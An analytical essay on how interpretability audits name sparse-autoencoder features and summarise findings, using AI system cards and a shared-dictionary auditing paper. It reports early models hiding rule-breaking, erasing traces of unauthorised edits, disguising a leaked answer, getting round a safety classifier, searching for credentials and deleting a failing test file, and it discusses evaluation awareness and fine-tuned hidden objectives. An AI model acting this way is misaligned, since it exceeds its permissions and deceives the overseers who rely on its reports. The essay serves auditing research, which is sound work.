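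"Quotations from morally questionable characters" would accurately describe the text that activates this feature, but a developer who read only that description would not expect the feature to affect advice about cars or health. "Toxic persona" describes the effect better. The researchers had reason to use this broader name because they had steered the feature and seen its effect on unrelated questions.

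### What a single name can cover

The name "strategic manipulation" appears in several episodes in the Mythos Preview card. In one, the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its task. In another, it edited files without permission and then ran commands that removed the traces. In a third, it accidentally saw the answer to a statistical question and submitted it with a widened confidence interval so the result would not look suspicious.

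The last two episodes clearly involve concealment, but searching for grading criteria doesn't have to. A feature for concealment would therefore be too narrow to cover all three episodes, and a feature for any purposeful searching would be too broad for the last two. Anthropic could narrow down what the feature represents by checking whether it also fires when the model searches for a file that a user asked it to find. It is unclear from the card whether the three episodes involve the same feature or several with similar names.

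In another episode, a training task required the model to delete files, but a bug had left it without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, while a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic worried that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally wrong to break. This worry depends heavily on the word "moral" in the label. If the feature also fires when the model apologises for a typing error, "regret about a mistake" might be a better label, and the episode would be less worrying. The card reports no intervention on this feature.

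For Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated whether a feature's alarming name was justified. A tool had returned 492 as the answer to a math problem, but the correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers asked whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

The researchers traced the answer with an attribution graph. One path led from the tool's result through a feature for numbers that end in 92. A stronger path led from a feature for numbers that end in 91, which had become active while the model was reading the question, before it called the tool. The model had apparently already worked out the answer and repeated it. The researchers found no sign that an intention to deceive had produced the number.

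However, features for deception and mistakes fired after the model had written 491. Anthropic concludes that the model recognised the discrepancy at that point and represented its own statement as misleading. The report had to give the order of events as well as the concept, because "a deception feature fired" would have been true whether the feature influenced the answer or only responded to it.

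The same investigation used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. For the token after "491", its output described the assistant as trying to give "a subtly wrong answer". The answer 491 was right, and only the claim about where it came from was false. The description was right that something was misleading but wrong about the details.

In a similar case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian when a user wrote, in English, about drinking vodka at night while their mother slept in the next room. An SAE feature that promotes words such as "Russia" and "Moscow" began firing on the word "next", before any mention of vodka. Anthropic interprets this as the model assuming that the user's native language was Russian. The feature's name supports only a connection with Russia. The narrower claim about the user comes from the activation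 oracle, which described a message in broken English, probably translated from Russian. Auditors could test this claim by comparing messages by Russian speakers on neutral topics with messages about Russia by native English speakers.

### From episodes to general statements

Most readers of a system card will see only its summary, which has to be broader than the analysis behind it. The introduction to the Mythos Preview card lists three cases where early versions of the model broke a rule and tried to hide it. It reports that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active in these cases, and Anthropic concludes that the models were aware their actions were deceptive.

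The detailed analysis supports this well for two of the cases. No concerning features were active while the model wrote the search that accidentally revealed the answer to the statistical question. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active afterwards, and features for avoiding suspicion became active as it chose the confidence interval. This change from accidental discovery to concealment makes the interpretation more convincing than any single feature name would.

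The third case is less clear. After a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, the model left a place for the setting, with a comment telling the user to add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, but an activation verbalizer (the newer name for Anthropic's activation oracle) described the model as treating the task as legitimate. In its detailed analysis, Anthropic concludes that the features indicate that the model is circumventing a check, but not that it believes this is wrong.

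The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, because a model could hide something while treating it as legitimate. But finding that a model circumvented a check is different from finding that it knew it was deceiving someone. A reader of the introduction would see only the second, stronger finding, stated for all three episodes.

The results on evaluation awareness were similarly described more broadly in the overview than in the detailed findings. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic weakened four directions, each obtained by subtracting the activations on one set of prompts from those on another. Two came from a published collection of prompts that do or do not indicate a test, one compared "testing" with "conversation", and one compared fiction with reality. Only weakening the direction that compared "testing" with "conversation" clearly increased misbehaviour in automated audits. In the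 overview, Anthropic reports that weakening "evaluation awareness representations" led to modest increases, which a reader could easily take to apply to all four directions.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used three different directions for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. All three increased misbehaviour moderately. Both cards use the heading "evaluation awareness", but it covers different things in each, so the results are hard to compare. A model could respond strongly to the idea of being watched without representing the concept of a test.

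The summary in the June 2026 card is broader still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user and is aware that they are transgressive. The earlier Mythos Preview card reported that features "often" indicated "some degree of awareness" that an action was unsafe or broke a rule. The two statements concern different models, so the later one may reflect stronger evidence. But "transgressive" can mean unsafe, forbidden or morally wrong, and a developer might respond differently to each.

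Summaries can also differ from the main text by accident. Anthropic later corrected the executive summary of the June card, which had described the alignment risk as "low" where the main text had "very low".

### What counts as one case

When an audit reports how common something is, the unit of text matters as much as the breadth of the concept. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied the activation verbalizer at the start of the model's replies and had a language model judge whether the resulting descriptions mentioned being in an evaluation. The results came from automated audits, in which another model plays the user, and from real use of the coding tool Claude Code.

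| What the researchers counted | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Single turns in automated audits | 7.6% |
| Separate conversations within the audits (awareness that the model did not express) | 28.7% |
| Complete audits | More than half |
| Single turns in Claude Code | About 0.3% |

A complete audit counts as positive if any one of its many turns is positive, so the share is higher for audits than for turns even when the model's behaviour is the same. Anthropic adds that some audits end with an open discussion of the test, which also raises the last figure for audits. A report could truthfully give either 7.6% or "most" as its headline result.

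The 7.6% also depends on how broadly one defines awareness. The researchers set aside another 9.4% of turns as ambiguous, and counting them would more than double the figure. As a cross-check, they trained a probe on prompts that do or do not mention a test, but its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. The card's four worked examples come from cases where both methods agreed, so they are good evidence that the phenomenon exists but not that the 7.6% is accurate.

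A verbalizer has no fixed dictionary, so it can describe concepts that an SAE has no feature for. In one training episode, the model deleted a test file that its change had broken. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, although the model never mentioned one. SAE features for rule-breaking fired too, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suggests that the SAE may have been too small to learn such a feature.

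The SAE's size is a plausible explanation, since SAEs often lack features for rare concepts, but readers can't judge it because the card's description of its SAE doesn't say how many features it has. The verbalizer may also have invented the grader. Anthropic warns that it can make up details, and a grader would be a natural guess because the task's instructions mentioned rewards for passing tests.

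The June card has a separate section on awareness of graders. According to its headings, this awareness differs between groups of coding environments, increases during training and is lower in deployment. The concept was previously a possible gap in the dictionary, and Anthropic now measures it as a separate category.

### Effects that the names did not predict

Anthropic's interventions on features also test whether the features' names are accurate, and some results were surprising. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have, and a feature called "unsafe and risky code" fired during the search. From that name, one might expect strengthening the feature to make the model search more persistently and weakening it to make it search less.

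Anthropic's researchers found that weakening the feature and strengthening it both reduced the search. The model did the task by ordinary means when they weakened the feature, and more often called the task unsafe and refused when they strengthened it. In some other settings, strengthening the feature moderately produced more misbehaviour, while strengthening it further produced refusals. The researchers suggest that the feature represents both the risky action and its bad connotations.

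The name describes where the feature fires but not this double effect. An auditor who tested only a strong increase might have called it a "refusal" feature, and one who tested only a decrease might have concluded that it causes the behaviour. As supporting evidence, Anthropic reports that the ten most similar emotion directions all represent negative, agitated emotions, such as "hateful" and "disgusted". But the highest cosine similarity is only 0.13, so the emotions can account for little of the feature's direction.

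The choice of group names matters too. Anthropic researchers cut off transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and steered the model as it continued. From a large set of candidate directions, they identified three groups with reliable effects. Steering with directions for positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for negative emotions and for personality traits related to careful work had the opposite effect.

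Positive emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless replies in similar transcripts without any steering, which makes the result more credible. However, the text's examples of positive emotions are "peaceful" and "relaxed", and its examples of negative ones are "frustration" and "paranoia". These differ in calmness as well as pleasantness, so "calm emotions" would fit the examples equally well. Testing joy and sadness separately would help show which label is better. This matters to developers because a cheerful model and a relaxed one are different training targets.

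A feature's name may also stop fitting as training continues. Anthropic trains its SAE on one snapshot of a model and applies it to others. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic checked that reconstruction error and sparsity remained stable on other snapshots. This shows that the dictionary still describes the activations, but it doesn't show that each feature still does the same thing. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during training. An auditor who tests a feature on one snapshot should therefore repeat the test on the released model before using the name there.

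### One dictionary for several models

System cards for different models are hard to compare partly because each new SAE has its own features. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose a dictionary that several models share. They train it on a panel of four models that read the same text. An encoder combines the activations of all four into one list of 65,536 feature strengths, $\mathbf{z}(x)$, and a separate decoder $D_i$ for each model turns this list back into that model's activations:

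$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}_i(x) = D_i\,\mathbf{z}(x).$$

To audit a new model, they keep the dictionary and its descriptions and fit only a new decoder, $D_\star$. Whatever this decoder fails to reconstruct is the residual,

$$\mathbf{r}_\star(x) = \mathbf{h}_\star(x) - D_\star\,\mathbf{z}(x),$$

on which they train a second, smaller SAE. The audit therefore has one list of features that the panel already had and another for what the panel misses.

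This makes comparisons easier but describes every new model at the panel's level of detail. Suppose the shared dictionary has a single feature for punctuation and the new model represents commas and full stops separately. The new decoder still gets only one direction for punctuation, roughly an average of the two. The difference between the marks ends up in the residual along with any new concepts, so a feature in the residual can be either a new concept or a finer version of a shared one.

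The feature strengths also come from the panel, not from the new model. If the shared dictionary fires on a passage about phishing, that shows only that the panel's models represent phishing there. Wu and Che therefore count such a firing as evidence about the new model only if the new model's decoder also uses the feature, the feature tracks the behaviour in question, or an intervention has an effect.

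### Planted objectives in the residual

Wu and Che tested the method on Mistral and Qwen, two open models of about 7 billion parameters, each with a dictionary trained on other models. They fine-tuned the models to plant three objectives: promoting an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's theory of epicycles, and slipping in advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then ranked features by how much more strongly each fired on transcripts with the planted behaviour than on matched controls.

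| Method | Average rank of the first relevant feature | Median ratio of firing, planted to control, for the top six |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 12 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder trained on two models | 9 | 10.7 |
| Shared dictionary and residual | 1 | 8.5 |

The shared dictionary put a relevant feature first in all six runs, three for each model. The other two methods have results only for Mistral. Wu and Che attribute the difference to the fact that shared features, such as those for ordinary chat phrases, are removed and could otherwise take the top places.

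The training data could also explain part of it. For the dessert brand on Mistral, the residual SAE learned 4,096 features from about 17,000 tokens, more than half of which came from transcripts about the planted objective. The other methods used 400 million training tokens, so their text was probably much more varied. An SAE trained largely on text about desserts can use many of its features for desserts. Training an ordinary SAE on the same small set of transcripts would show how much the shared dictionary adds. Judging by the ratios in the last column, the residual SAE's features seem no more selective than those of the other methods.

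A high rank also doesn't show how broad the finding is. The strongest contexts for the dessert objective included "Consider Lunaria Mousse" and "signature mousse cakes". A feature for the brand, for mousse or for recommending desserts could have produced these examples, and any of the three would count as relevant to the objective. An auditor who didn't know the planted objective would have to test recommendations for other brands and recipes for ordinary mousse to tell which it was.

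The researchers already had transcripts with and without the behaviour, so the experiment doesn't simulate an auditor who doesn't yet know what behaviour to look for. The teams in Marks and colleagues' study had to find out what was odd about their model before they could make such a comparison.

Wu and Che also subtracted a combination of the top six feature directions while the model wrote its answers, and the share of answers with the planted behaviour fell from 100% to zero. This is evidence about the six features as a group, whereas the ranking concerns a single feature. They report that the matched controls were unaffected, but the controls had never shown the planted behaviour, so suppressing it could not have changed their score. They note that such interventions can make answers generic, and they call the result diagnostic.

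### What the support lists add

For each shared feature, the audit report lists how strongly every model's decoder uses it. Wu and Che show this list instead of a coarse label such as "shared" or "specific to one model". The support of feature $j$ in model $m$ is

$$a_{m,j} = \log\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_{m,j}\|}{\tau_m},$$

leaving out a small constant, where $\mathbf{d}_{m,j}$ is the feature's direction in that model's decoder and $\tau_m$ is the median length of the model's directions. A value of zero means that the feature has a direction of typical length. The table has three examples from the dictionary to which the researchers attached Mistral.

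| Feature description, shortened | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo | Mistral (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, secret tracking and other harmful requests | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Wording that introduces a possibility, such as "allowed him to" | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Robots and futuristic technology | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Qwen's support is as low for robots and for a grammatical construction as it is for harmful requests in the first row. In these examples, support depends more on the model than on the concept, so the first row alone does not establish that Qwen hardly represents harmful requests. The other dictionary has a clearer exception in a feature for creative professions, for which Qwen's support is 0.61, compared with at most 0.23 for its other three examples. An auditor should therefore compare each value with the same model's values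 for other features.

The lists give more information than a label about which models use a feature, but they don't show how broad the feature is. For that, the reader still depends on a language model's description, and Wu and Che treat that description as a hypothesis. The first description in the table combines rumours, stolen passwords and secret tracking, and ends with a general phrase about deceptive or harmful requests. The published examples don't show whether the feature fires on harmful requests without deception, such as a request for help with an assault.

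The residual can also have a problem of breadth, as an audit of Qwen on political topics shows. Qwen's residual features concerned emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest and law-and-order arguments. Weakening them reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42% on the tested prompts. But the shared dictionary already had features for public order, civil liberties and media regulation, so the residual may contain Qwen's particular way of handling these subjects rather than a political concept that the other models lack.

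Wu and Che describe the finding as relative to their panel of four models, all from Western developers. If the panel had included models with a training history closer to Qwen's, the same features might have counted as ordinary. Calling the features "unusual" without mentioning the panel would turn a comparison into a claim about Qwen alone.

### What readers learn about the choice

Proposals for better audit reports are mostly about audits in general. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer and colleagues ask for six kinds of context: the auditor's identity, the scope of the evaluation, its methodology, the auditor's access to resources, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review. They found that most existing reports omitted important context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access to the model. An auditor could describe the level of detail under scope or methodology,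 but none of the six headings is specifically about it.

Wu and Che offer a template for findings about a model's internals. Each finding should be reported with a one-sentence claim and its source, either the shared dictionary or the residual. Next should come the features' identifiers, descriptions and strongest examples, then the evidence from behaviour and interventions. The last entry covers the scope, meaning the panel, the texts, the layer and any open problems. A reader can use this information to trace a broad claim back to particular features.

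The template does not require auditors to explain why they made a claim as broad or narrow as they did. One auditor could report a set of features as "law-and-order framing" and another could report the same features as "support for emergency powers", and both reports would be complete by the template's standard. The table compares the information given in the atlas paper and in the Mythos Preview card's section on the model's internals.

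| Fact about the choice | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Wu and Che |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the layer | About two-thirds of the way through | 60% of the way through |
| Dictionary size | Not given | 65,536 shared features, with 4,096 or 8,192 for the residual |
| Number of features active at once | Not given | 16 or 32 for the residual; a suggested 100 to 200 for the shared dictionary |
| How the auditors selected features | Concepts listed in advance, plus features noticed in transcripts | Contrast between two sets of transcripts |
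| Test of the names on new text | None reported | Recommended, but the sample records show no scores |
| Agreement between random seeds | Not reported | Reported for reconstruction and ranks, not for individual features |
| Near-duplicate features | Not reported | Not reported |
| Comparison with another method | Activation verbalizer and, for evaluation awareness, a probe | SAE and crosscoder, on one of the two models |
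| Broader or narrower names considered | Not reported | Not reported |

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill, since dictionary size and the number of active features are single numbers. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a missing feature for graders is surprising. A developer with commercial reasons to withhold them could still say whether a dictionary twice the size gave the same result. Measuring agreement between seeds and searching for near-duplicates take more work, and matter most when a report counts features or treats two of them as separate findings.

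The last row is harder to fill because auditors rarely record the names they rejected. It would help if audits printed the closest rejected name with a case that distinguishes it from the chosen one, as the coffin did for "coffee". For "strategic manipulation", that case could be an ordinary file search on which the feature did not activate.

Even a full record has limited use if readers can't see the texts. Wu and Che withhold their political prompts and the strongest examples for the related features, partly to protect collaborators who could face risks in some countries. They offer the material to researchers with a documented need. The precaution is reasonable, but until someone else examines the prompts, readers can't confirm how broad "political framing" is.
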